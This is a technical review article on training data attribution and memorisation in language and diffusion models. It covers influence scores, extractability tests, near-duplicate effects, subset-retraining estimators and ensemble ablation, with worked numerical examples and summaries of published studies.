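# Which training examples shape a generative model's outputs, and which ones it memorises

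## What it means for a record to influence an output or to be memorised

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or table rows after training on a large collection of existing ones, called training records. Training data attribution scores each training record by its effect on a particular output of the model. Research on memorisation studies records that a model has learned individually, beyond the patterns they share with other records. People use both to debug models, choose training data, find leaks of private information and argue about copyright. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, trace the current field to 2017, when Koh and Liang showed how to estimate from gradients what removing one record would do to a neural network. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) notes that there are several competing definitions of memorisation,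 and studies that seem to disagree have sometimes measured different things.

### How language models and diffusion models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a next token and appends it. It can sample at random from the model's probabilities or always take the likeliest token (greedy decoding), which yields the same continuation every time. This choice affects whether the model reproduces a memorised passage. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9 to the 50th power,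 or about one in 200, so random sampling will seldom reproduce it even though greedy decoding always will.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training algorithm takes an image x, picks one of many noise levels t, and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise ε to get α·x + σ·ε, where α and σ depend on t. The network receives the mixture and t, and estimates the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, from the highest noise level to the lowest. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) derived the exact minimum of this loss for a finite training set in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*. A model that reached this minimum could output only training images. Real networks produce new images because they fall short of it.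 When Gu and colleagues trained a model on the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10, none of 10,000 generated images counted as a copy. With 1,000 photographs and ten times as many passes through the data, more than 90% of the generated images did.

### Influence and the memorisation score

Take a training set S, a record z in it, and a query q, which might be a sentence, an image or a table row. Let f(q) be some measure of how the trained model behaves on q, such as the probability it gives to q. The influence of z on q is then

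influence(z → q) = E[f(q) trained on S] − E[f(q) trained on S without z]

E stands for the expected value over training runs. It is needed because two runs on identical data produce different models, since the starting parameters and the order of the records are random. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that a single pair of runs differing in one document is too noisy to show that document's effect. Their version of the formula also averages over random subsets of the data, so the same set of models can be used for every record.

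A positive influence means that the record strengthens the measured behaviour, and a negative influence means that the record weakens it. The larger the absolute value, the stronger the effect. For language models, f is usually the log-probability of a text or the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly. For diffusion models, f is often the denoising loss, which reverses the signs because a helpful record lowers the loss.

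The memorisation score is the special case where q is z itself. It measures how much better the model does on a record because it trained on that record. It is also called self-influence or counterfactual memorisation. A sentence that any competent model would predict scores near zero, even if the model predicts it perfectly. A garbled page that the model cannot learn even by training on it also scores near zero.

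The everyday word "memorised" does not distinguish between three questions. To find which records shaped a particular output, one needs influence scores for that output. To find records that the model fits only because it saw them, one needs memorisation scores. To check for leaks, one has to look at what the model generates and see which records it reproduces. A record's copy count is the number of generated samples that reproduce it.

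### A worked example with ten records

Suppose a model outputs phrases in proportion to how often they occur in its training data. Its ten training records contain phrase A once, phrase B five times, and four other phrases once each. Retraining this model only means recounting the phrases, so each record's influence can be calculated exactly.

| Record removed | Probability of A | Probability of B | Influence on A | Influence on B |
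|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.500 | | |
| The A record | 0 | 0.556 | +0.100 | −0.056 |
| One B record | 0.111 | 0.444 | −0.011 | +0.056 |

The A record has a memorisation score of 0.100, nearly double the 0.056 of any B record, because the model cannot produce A without it, whereas removing one B record leaves four others that supply B. But the model produces B five times as often, so 1,000 samples should contain about 500 copies of B and 100 of A. Ranking the records by memorisation score therefore puts A, tied with the other phrases that appear once, above every B record, while ranking them by copy count puts the B records above A. The negative numbers arise because probabilities sum to one, so removing a record of one phrase raises the probabilities of the others.

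Real text behaves similarly. Among two million news articles, Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 with at least one near-duplicate. For these articles, the memorisation score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. By contrast, studies that search generated text for copies find that repetition makes copying more common. Both findings are right, and the toy model shows both effects.

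Influence scores for single records can badly understate the combined effect of a group. Removing all five B records lowers the probability of B from 0.500 to zero, but their separate influences add up to only 0.278. A publisher who gets one of five copies of an article withdrawn from a training set may therefore change the model's outputs very little.

### Deciding what counts as a reproduction

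For text, the usual criterion is extractability. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the string follows some k tokens in the training data and the model, given those k tokens, produces the string under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) set the lengths that many later studies use, in which the model is given 32 tokens and must reproduce the next 32 exactly. Its "memorization score" is the share of those next 32 tokens that match, which differs from the memorisation score defined above because it does not involve a second model trained without the record.

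A model can reproduce a passage verbatim without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving the language model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training data ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of those it had not, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent copying would therefore be expected from predictability alone. With continuations of 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one unseen passage behind the 0.04% was contaminated by text from the training data. The conventional length of 32 tokens falls between these two.

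This check needs no retraining, so it can be run on large models. It compares different texts in one model, whereas the memorisation score compares one text across different models, so the two can give different results. A passage repeated many times would easily pass Cooper and colleagues' check but still have a low memorisation score, as phrase B does.

Failing to extract a text is only weak evidence that a model has not memorised it. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language model Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigned to the original prose in a later book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. They found that 68.5% of the novel lay in passages with higher probabilities than any of that prose. Only 12.3% of the novel would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. They count the rest of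 the 68.5% as memorised but not extractable, since some of those passages would need more attempts than anyone could make.

Generated images and table rows almost never match a record exactly, so researchers measure distance instead. A fixed cut-off works badly, because a picture of plain sky is close to a great many other pictures of plain sky. The distance ratio test uses a relative measure:

r = (distance to the nearest training record) ÷ (distance to the second nearest)

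A sample counts as a copy if r is below a threshold, usually one third. The threshold has no theoretical basis. Gu and colleagues took it from Yoon and others, who found that it agreed with human judgements of copying. If a generated image lies at distance 2 from its nearest training image and 10 from the next, r is 0.2 and the image counts as a copy. If a slightly cropped version of the nearest image is then added to the training set, at distance 2.1 from the generated one, r rises to 2 ÷ 2.1, or 0.95, and the same generated image no longer counts as a copy. The images that models copy most are often the ones with many duplicates in the training set, so the test tends to fail where copying is most likely.

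The remedy is to remove near-duplicates before searching for neighbours, as *Learning $\omega$-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) does for the image collection ImageNet. That paper also uses a looser threshold, flagging a sample when the second distance is more than 1.82 times the first (a ratio below about 0.55). A sample at distances 4 and 10 would count as a copy under that rule but not under the one-third rule, so copying rates from different papers are not directly comparable. The test can also err in the other direction, because an unusual record with no close neighbours can make r small for a sample that only vaguely resembles it.

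The percentage of samples that the test flags does not show how many times each training record was copied. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a rise in this percentage, in its own measurements, does not give the number of distinct records copied either. A hundred flagged samples could be copies of a hundred records or of one. In *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) count the copies of each table row by assigning each flagged sample to the row nearest to it.

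*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) argues that the memorisation score is better than nearest-neighbour tests for judging individual records, because it directly measures how much the model depends on a record. That is right if dependence is the concern. But it is the wrong measure for someone whose medical record keeps appearing in generated data, since this can happen even when the record's score is low.

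### Grading an attribution method

Exact influence scores require retraining, so most attribution methods estimate them with less computation, and the estimates need checking. Whether the top-ranked records resemble the output is an unreliable test. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) note that two images can look alike without one having much effect on how the model treats the other. They argue that a useful method should predict what would happen if the training set changed.

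The most literal check, leave-one-out, is to retrain the model without each record in turn and compare the measured changes with the predicted ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *dattri* with 5,000 images of handwritten digits, retraining 5,000 models for each type of classifier. Every method they could run did better than chance on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but none worked well on a small neural network. This is probably partly due to the noise that Zhang and colleagues describe, since removing one record in 5,000 changes a network less than changing its random starting point does.

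Park and colleagues' alternative, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), changes many records at once. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training set, often half of it each time, then trains a model on each subset and measures f(q). The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the records in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance. The *dattri* benchmark uses 50 retrained models. For diffusion models, *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 192 models, three trained on each of 64 random halves, and averaged the loss over 1,000 noise levels for every sample.

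The LDS depends only on how the summed scores rank the subsets. In the ten-record example, each B record has an influence of +0.056 on phrase B and every other record −0.056. For one half of the data with four B records and another with one, the summed scores differ by 0.33, while the true probabilities of B are 0.80 and 0.20, a gap of 0.60. Halves with more B records still always rank higher on both measures, so the LDS is a perfect 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that rank correlation does not measure whether predicted changes have the right size. Adding up separate scores also leaves out interactions, such as two records that matter only together.

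A low LDS can also be misleading. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that randomness in retraining pulls the LDS towards zero however many subsets one uses. With R training runs per subset, the measured correlation is roughly the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of the variance from retraining noise to the variance from the choice of subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for a language model on a question-answering task. By that formula, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score about 0.39 on the images and 0.49 on the text, even with five runs per subset. A method's lower LDS on one task may therefore be due entirely to retraining noise. Vary and colleagues estimate this noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it,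 which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The removal test is cruder but closer to what people want to do in practice. The evaluator removes the top-ranked records, retrains the model, and measures how much the output or the rate of copying changes. The test needs a control because removing any data changes the model. Fang and colleagues trained a diffusion model for tabular data on Adult, a dataset of census records, and 31.33% of the rows it generated were copies by the distance ratio test. Removing the 10% of records with the highest copy counts reduced this to 19.35%, while removing a random 10% reduced it to 26.35%, so the ranking accounts for only 7 points of the 12-point drop.

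Whether removing a record helps also depends on what one measures afterwards. In the ten-record example, no record has a higher memorisation score than A. Deleting A completely stops the model from producing A, but it also raises the probability of phrase B, the model's most common phrase, from 0.50 to 0.556.

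## Withholding documents from language models

The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to train models with and without it, but doing this one document at a time takes too many training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) shows that estimating one record's memorisation score with a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs without that record. Every record needs its own runs, so 50,000 records at a standard error of 0.1 would take about five million. The paper's alternative method needs a few thousand, and researchers have since used it on language models.

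### One set of models for every record

Feldman and Zhang draw random subsets of the training set, each containing 70% of the records, and train one model on each subset. They test every model on every query. To find the influence of record z on query q, they subtract the average f(q) of the models trained without z from the average f(q) of the models trained with it. The same subtraction with z as the query gives z's memorisation score.

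Each subset includes most of the records, and a model trained on it counts as "with" for those records and "without" for the others, so no record needs a model trained specifically for it. The rest of the training data also differs between models, but any other record is about equally likely to be present in either group, so its effect cancels out if there are enough models.

Suppose A is a recipe, B is a news report, and C is a lightly edited copy of B from another website. Eight models train on the same large body of other text, and each also trains on a different one of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C, including none of them. The table gives the share of tokens each model predicts correctly in A and in B.

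| Records included | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, C | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B, C | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The four models trained on A average 0.9 on A and the other four average 0.3, so A has a memorisation score of 0.6. Grouping the same eight models by whether they trained on B gives averages of 0.90 and 0.55 on B, so B has a memorisation score of 0.35. The four trained on C average 0.85 on B and the other four average 0.60, so C has an influence of 0.25 on B. The average on B is 0.725 with or without A in the training data, so A has no influence on B. Testing the models on C as well would complete a three-by-three matrix of influences without any more training.

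The bound on the estimate's error does not depend on the number of records. For a measure between 0 and 1, Feldman and Zhang proved that the expected squared error is at most about 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t), where t is the number of models and p is the share of records included or the share omitted, whichever is smaller. With 4,000 models and p = 0.3, the typical error is at most about 0.035, whether there are 50,000 records or 50 million.

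That error still matters when someone searches a huge matrix for its largest entries, since some entries will be large by luck. Feldman and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with two independent sets of 2,000 models. They looked for pairs of images in which a memorised training image had an influence above 0.15 on a test image. One set of models yielded 1,095 pairs and the other 1,062, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other.

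Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to what leave-one-out on the full data would measure, but fewer models are then trained without any given record. The estimate is a record's average influence within these smaller training sets, which can differ a lot from its influence within the full dataset if the data contain near-duplicates.

### Which documents get high scores

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues then carried out the first large application of this method to language models. They took the first 2,097,152 documents from each of three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each collection they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. They measured the share of tokens that each model predicted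 correctly, given the true preceding text.

On RealNews, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in documents they had trained on and 31.1% in new ones. The difference implies an average memorisation score of about 0.165, and the averages for the other two collections are between 0.16 and 0.17. Most documents score close to the average, but a few score much higher. On RealNews, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2 during training, while 99.5% scored above 0.1 at some point.

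These figures probably overstate how much a typical language model memorises from a single document. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data, and accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes. But 112 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found stronger and longer-lasting memorisation in larger models.

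Most of the documents at the top of the ranking are unusual in form. Examples from RealNews include a report on employment discrimination written entirely in capitals (0.65), a page mixing English and Arabic (0.58) and a soup recipe laid out as a list (0.58). Ordinary news stories about specific events, such as one about a Texas student's suspension (0.28), rank lower. Articles generated from templates are near the bottom. Two of these, both scoring about 0.036, announce new stock options in nearly the same words, with different companies, dates and prices.

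Scores peak for documents of middling difficulty, which a model can learn but cannot guess from the rest of the data.

Differences between websites follow the same pattern. A television listings site has high scores, and so does the United Nations Digital Library, probably because many of its documents are multilingual. Hotair.com, a commentary site that often quotes other outlets, has low scores, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the duplicated text is the reason.

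### From memorised documents to new text

The 400 models also show which training documents affect predictions on text outside the training set. For most validation documents (documents kept out of training for testing), no single training document had much influence. Where one did, the two texts usually overlapped heavily. Zhang and colleagues give these examples from RealNews:

| Influence on the validation document | Training document's memorisation score | Relation between the two |
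|---|---|---|
| 0.378 | 0.378 | Same article, at http and https addresses |
| 0.121 | 0.165 | Nearly identical report on two websites |
| 0.067 | 0.144 | Two slightly different versions of an ice hockey report |
| 0.036 | 0.209 | Two reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed |

The researchers could see no relation between documents in pairs with an influence below 0.02. The first pair is a leak between the training and validation sets. Because the two texts are identical, the training document's influence on the validation text must equal its memorisation score.

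Documents with low memorisation scores never had a large influence on any validation document, but the largest influence on validation text also drops sharply for scores above about 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these highly memorised documents are poor-quality text that would not help a model predict anything else. Others may contain useful information that does not come up in the validation set. This complicates the hypothesis that models must memorise rare examples to do well on rare cases, since the most strongly memorised text seems to help the least.

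Zhang and colleagues also measured the influence of training documents on 24,576 texts generated by Grover-Mega, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on all of RealNews. The largest influences were only about half as big as on validation text. One reason is that Grover-Mega trained on many documents that none of the 400 small models had. A more basic limitation is that the experiment identifies documents that help the small models predict Grover-Mega's text, which need not be the documents that led Grover-Mega to write it.

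### Deduplication and the number of models

Removing near-duplicates from C4 hardly changed the distribution of scores. Deduplication had removed only about 3% of the documents in the version Zhang and colleagues used, which still contained many near-identical pages, such as automatic placeholders on a school alumni website that differed only in the person's name and school. The four placeholders they print have scores between 0.02 and 0.04. The top of the ranking was mostly unaffected, as expected, because documents with many near-duplicates rarely rank that high.

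The rankings become stable with well under 400 models. Zhang and colleagues split their models into separate groups, ranked the documents with each group and compared the rankings. With 96 models per group, the rank correlation was already levelling off near 1. A ranking from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, though this figure is inflated because the 400 include the 192.

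The ranking of documents is stable for a given measure, but somewhat less so across reasonable measures. Replacing each model's accuracy with its log-odds, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, changed the ranking more than the last 200 models did. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.947 on RealNews, 0.903 on C4 and 0.944 on Wiki40B.

### Low scores for text that comes out anyway

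Repetition lowers the score of news report B in the eight-model example, as it did for the repeated phrase in the ten-record example. B scores 0.35 and recipe A scores 0.6, although models trained on B predict B as well as models trained on A predict A.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested how much this matters in a real language model. They took GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and trained it further on questions and answers from the Natural Questions dataset. Their 1,500 training records consisted of 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five. Each group contained an original record and four variants, each with one token of the answer replaced by a random one. They trained 1,000 versions of the model, including each record in each version with a probability of one half, and computed the influence of every record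 on itself and on every other record. These influences form a 1,500 by 1,500 matrix, with the memorisation scores, which they call self-influence, on its diagonal.

Here f is the loss with its sign reversed, so that positive influences are helpful. To see what the model would reproduce, they also trained it on all 1,500 records, gave it each question and compared its answer with the original. They measured the overlap in word sequences with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1.

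| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence ÷ second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates have about a third of the self-influence of unique records and five times the overlap with the original text. The two groups' self-influence scores barely overlap, given standard deviations of 0.286 for unique records and 0.133 for those with near-duplicates. A ranking by self-influence would therefore put almost all the records with near-duplicates at the bottom, so anyone using it to decide which records to check for leaks would leave the ones the model comes closest to reproducing until last.

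Many of these answers are not extractable in the strict sense. According to one record, a fish wholesaler named Lee Lantz invented the name "Chilean Seabass" in 1977. The model's answer follows the original sentence by sentence, but gives the wholesaler's name as John L. L. Smith and the date as the 1960s. Its BLEU score is 0.499, well above average for the group. The close paraphrase may still matter for copyright, but getting the name wrong makes a considerable difference for privacy.

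Near-duplicates lower a score less when the subsets are small, because models trained without a document then often lack its near-duplicates too. If each model in the eight-model example trains on a share r of the records, B's score becomes 0.6 − 0.5r, while A's stays at 0.6. B's score is then 0.475 for the quarter-sized subsets that Zhang and colleagues used, 0.35 for halves, 0.25 for Feldman and Zhang's 70%, and 0.10 for leave-one-out on the full data.

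### How common near-duplicates are

Meeus and colleagues created their near-duplicates artificially, but real training data also contain many. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined in the Pile, a widely used training collection, also had at least one variant that differed by four tokens or fewer. Many deduplication tools remove only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, so a few well-placed changes are enough for a passage to escape removal.

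Slightly altered copies of a passage reinforce each other almost as much as exact copies do. Shilov and colleagues inserted ten versions of each of 100 synthetic passages, about 100 tokens long, into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They measured how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from similar ones it had not trained on, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave 0.90, while one original and nine variants with four tokens changed gave 0.87. A single copy gave 0.59. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that, in later results from this line of work, variants with 10% of the text changed have 60–80% of the effect of an exact copy.

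Deleting every exact copy of a passage may not stop a model from producing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by training models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They identified the 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages.

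Liu and colleagues searched the data for a random sample of these surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. They then applied a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed passage. This reduced the survivors to about 1%, many of them predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Near-duplicates therefore account for much of the original 40%. Researchers who withhold only the exact text can wrongly conclude that the model never depended on its content.

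### Using the whole row of influences

Meeus and colleagues propose looking at the influence of all training records on a text, rather than only the text's influence on itself. For a unique record, one influence is usually much larger than the rest, while a record with four near-duplicates has five large influences. They summarise this with the Top-1 Influence Margin, the largest influence divided by the second largest. In the eight-model example, B's margin is 0.35 ÷ 0.25, or 1.4.

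They tested the margin on real data by training 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They excluded photographs with below-median self-influence and looked for the lowest margins among the rest. The photograph with the lowest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two were visibly near-duplicates, as were the pairs for the next five photographs on the list. These results are encouraging, but six examples are not enough to tell how many near-duplicates the method misses.

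The median cut-off is likely to cause misses. In the text experiment, two thirds of the records are unique, with an average self-influence of 1.410, so the median lies among them. The cut-off would exclude nearly all the records with near-duplicates, whose self-influence averages 0.495. Dropping the cut-off is also a problem, because a text that no record influences much can have a low margin too. Its margin is the ratio of two small, noisy numbers.

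A low margin also shows only that the training data contains other texts closely related to this one. Someone worried about leaks could use low margins to find groups of related records, but would still have to check what the model generates.

### What the full matrix costs

Computing the matrix takes little computation once the models are trained. Meeus and colleagues calculated 2.25 million influences from 1.5 million measurements, one for each combination of model and record. For the two million RealNews documents, the full matrix would have 4.4 trillion entries and take up about 18 terabytes at four bytes each, but nobody would need to store it. A program can calculate any row from the roughly 840 million measurements for 400 models and the lists of which documents each model trained on.

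Training the models takes most of the computation. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on the image collection ImageNet. By the times they report, each took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors, which comes to roughly 800,000 processor-hours in total for a classifier that was already behind the state of the art in 2020. Meeus and colleagues reduced the computation by starting every run from the same pretrained model, GPT-Neo. As a result, their influence estimates cover only the 1,500 records they added, not the text GPT-Neo had already trained on.

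They also checked how many models they needed, and the self-influence estimates had almost stopped varying once they had 500. But this check covers only the diagonal of the matrix. Most other influences are smaller, so the same amount of noise affects them more. The margin between a record and its closest rival depends on one of these other influences.

To speed up their experiments on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained most of the network once, on all the images, and retrained only its last layer on each subset. This made each run 720 times faster, but the number of images with memorisation scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The earlier layers had already memorised the images, so retraining the last layer without an image did not remove that image's effect.

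Two models are enough for an unbiased estimate. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing the memorisation of private text, points out that if the data is split randomly in half and a model is trained on each half, every record is seen by exactly one of the two models. The difference between the models on a record is correct on average, but it includes the noise of that one split and those two training runs. Such differences could be informative when averaged over thousands of records of one type, but they are a poor basis for ranking individual records.

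Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, save money by running many experiments within a single training run. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the data for ten experiments on topics such as memorisation, poisoned data and mathematical reasoning. In one experiment, which reproduced Liu and colleagues' finding, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data. They also devised a test for interference between the experiments and found very little. The approach can measure the effect of texts that researchers choose and insert before training, but it cannot rank the documents already in the data.

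## Exact leave-one-out in an ensemble of diffusion models

Training hundreds of models on random subsets gives a record's average effect, but doesn't show what one particular output would have been without that record. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) built an image generator that can show this without retraining. It is an ensemble of about 20 diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove a training image's influence on an output, they switch off every member that trained on the image and generate the output again with the rest.

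### A code for every image

Each training image has a binary code with one digit per member. A 1 means that the member trains on the image, and a 0 means that it does not. Every code contains the same number of 1s, and no two images share a code. With four members (W, X, Y and Z) and two 1s per code, there are exactly six codes, enough for six images:

| Image | Code | Members that train on it | Left after removing image 1 |
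|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100 | W, X | None |
| 2 | 1010 | W, Y | Y |
| 3 | 1001 | W, Z | Z |
| 4 | 0110 | X, Y | Y |
| 5 | 0101 | X, Z | Z |
| 6 | 0011 | Y, Z | Y, Z |

Removing image 1 means switching off W and X. Neither Y nor Z trained on image 1, but every other image was used to train at least one of them. Another image would disappear only if W and X were the only models trained on it, and no other image has that code. If the codes could have different numbers of 1s, an image that only W trained on would disappear too.

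The number of possible codes grows very fast with the number of ensemble members. With 22 members and 11 per image, there are 705,432 codes, more than enough to give each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images a different one. So 22 training runs can replace the 50,001 that leave-one-out would take.

After the removal, the remaining images no longer all have the same weight. In the table, images 2 to 5 are still in half of the active members, but image 6 is now in all of them. With 22 members, another image can end up in anywhere from 1 to 11 of the 11 that remain. In an earlier paper on the method, *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), Dai and Gifford proved that keeping the other images equally weighted after every removal would take at least as many members as images.

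### Generating the same picture again

At each denoising step, every member estimates the noise in the picture and the ensemble uses the average estimate. To remove image 1, the ensemble averages only the estimates from Y and Z. Dai and Gifford reuse all the random noise that went into the original picture, so any difference comes from the change of model. The comparison is informative because separately trained diffusion models tend to turn the same noise into similar pictures. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports that models trained independently on CIFAR-10 gave nearly indistinguishable images from the same noise.

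Removing each training image in turn gives a set of alternative pictures. Dai and Gifford define the counterfactual radius as the distance from the original picture to the most different alternative.

Generating 50,000 alternatives to a single picture takes up to a few days, so they also devised a faster approximation, differential ablation. Each member has a weight, initially 1, and a program calculates the finished picture's response to a tiny change in each weight. Removing image 1 changes the four weights from 1, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 2, 2, so the approximation subtracts the responses for W and X and adds those for Y and Z. Scoring another training image then takes another sum of the same responses instead of another run of the sampler.

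This assumes that large changes in the weights affect the picture in proportion to small ones, but here every weight either doubles or drops to zero. The method also always gives images 1 and 6 the same score, even if the picture is a copy of one of them. Removing image 6 changes the weights to 2, 2, 0, 0, so its predicted effect is equal in size and opposite to that of image 1. This matters less in a big ensemble. With 22 members and 8,192 images, only about 1% of images would have such an opposite.

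### The check against retraining

Dai and Gifford compared ablation with ordinary leave-one-out on 384 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a 16-member ensemble and 385 single models, one on all 384 images and the others each with a different image left out. The single models started from identical parameters and were trained on the images in the same order, with a black image replacing the one left out.

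The ensemble and the single models generate different pictures, so their rankings can't be compared directly. Dai and Gifford instead compared each ranking with visual similarity. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the 8 training images closest in pixel distance and the 8 whose removal changed the picture most, then counted how often the two lists shared at least one image. They did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes.

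| Pictures with an overlap, out of 1,024 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 159 | 159 |
| Ablation | 272 | 296 |
| Retraining | 283 | 306 |
| Differential ablation | 838 | 659 |

Ablation and retraining have almost the same overlap with visual similarity. This is encouraging, but they may still pick out different images, since two rankings can each overlap with a third ranking about a quarter of the time and be unrelated to each other. The low overlap for retraining could mean that visually similar images often have little effect, but it could also be partly due to retraining noise, despite the matched training runs.

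The figure of 838 is harder to explain. A faithful approximation to ablation should have scored about 272, so differential ablation must be ranking different images at the top. It may be biased towards lookalikes, or it may be the better measure of influence. Switching off half the members can produce a very different picture, and its distance from the original then depends largely on where the sampler ended up. Differential ablation avoids this problem because it measures only small changes around the original picture. A model trained on only 384 digits probably copies a good deal, so the lookalikes could well be the most influential images. Dai and Gifford caution against treating agreement with visual similarity as a sign of accuracy. Removing each method's top 8 images and measuring the effect would help to decide between these explanations.

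Until someone does that, the approximation is a poor guide to what exact ablation would find. Dai and Gifford report that it predicts the effects of ablation well over all the training images, but it could still be wrong at the very top of the ranking. Their galleries of generated pictures beside plausible-looking sources come from ensembles with small training sets and also rely on the differential version. Exact ablation might have produced less convincing pairs.

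### Larger training sets, weaker attribution

The main experiment used 23 ensembles, most with 22 members, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The images came from seven collections of digits, clothes, photographs, faces and art. In 16 of the ensembles, Dai and Gifford removed one image at a time. In the other seven, they removed all the photographs of one celebrity or all the works of one artist. They computed the exact alternatives for 100 pictures from most ensembles, but for only 6 from each of the two trained on 50,000 small photographs.

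The counterfactual radius fell roughly as a power law as the training set grew. Extrapolating this trend to a model trained on 100 million images, about 600 times as many as their largest ensemble had, gives a radius of about 7 in pixel distance, which Dai and Gifford consider imperceptible. The trend is clearest for pixel distance. The decline was statistically significant at the 5% level for only two of the four neural-network measures they tried, which are meant to track what a picture looks like or depicts.

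Combining seven collections also leaves open whether the cause is the amount of data or the kind of picture. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, addressed this with 24 ensembles and comparisons within single collections. The radius again fell with training set size, and a power law accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles in pixel distance and 59% in a measure of meaning. They then tested three other explanations:

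| Possible cause of the decline | Test | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| The ensemble design | 1,282 single models, retrained from scratch | 256 and 1,024 |
| One image is a smaller share of a larger set | Always remove one of 96 random groups | 256 to 8,192 |
| Images in small sets get more passes | Same number of passes for both sets | 10,627 and 162,770 |

The radius fell significantly every time, and also in ensembles that generate faces from text prompts. In the test with 96 groups, removing about 85 random digits out of 8,192 changed the pictures less than removing two or three out of 256. A single image's shrinking share of the data therefore cannot fully explain the fall.

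### Pictures that no single image changes

Dai and Gifford call a generated picture unattributable if its radius is exactly zero, meaning that it stays the same whichever training image one removes. Tiny numerical differences make a radius of zero practically impossible when pixels can take any value, so they trained an ensemble on MNIST digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 pictures it generated, 14 had no pixel that changed when any one training image was removed.

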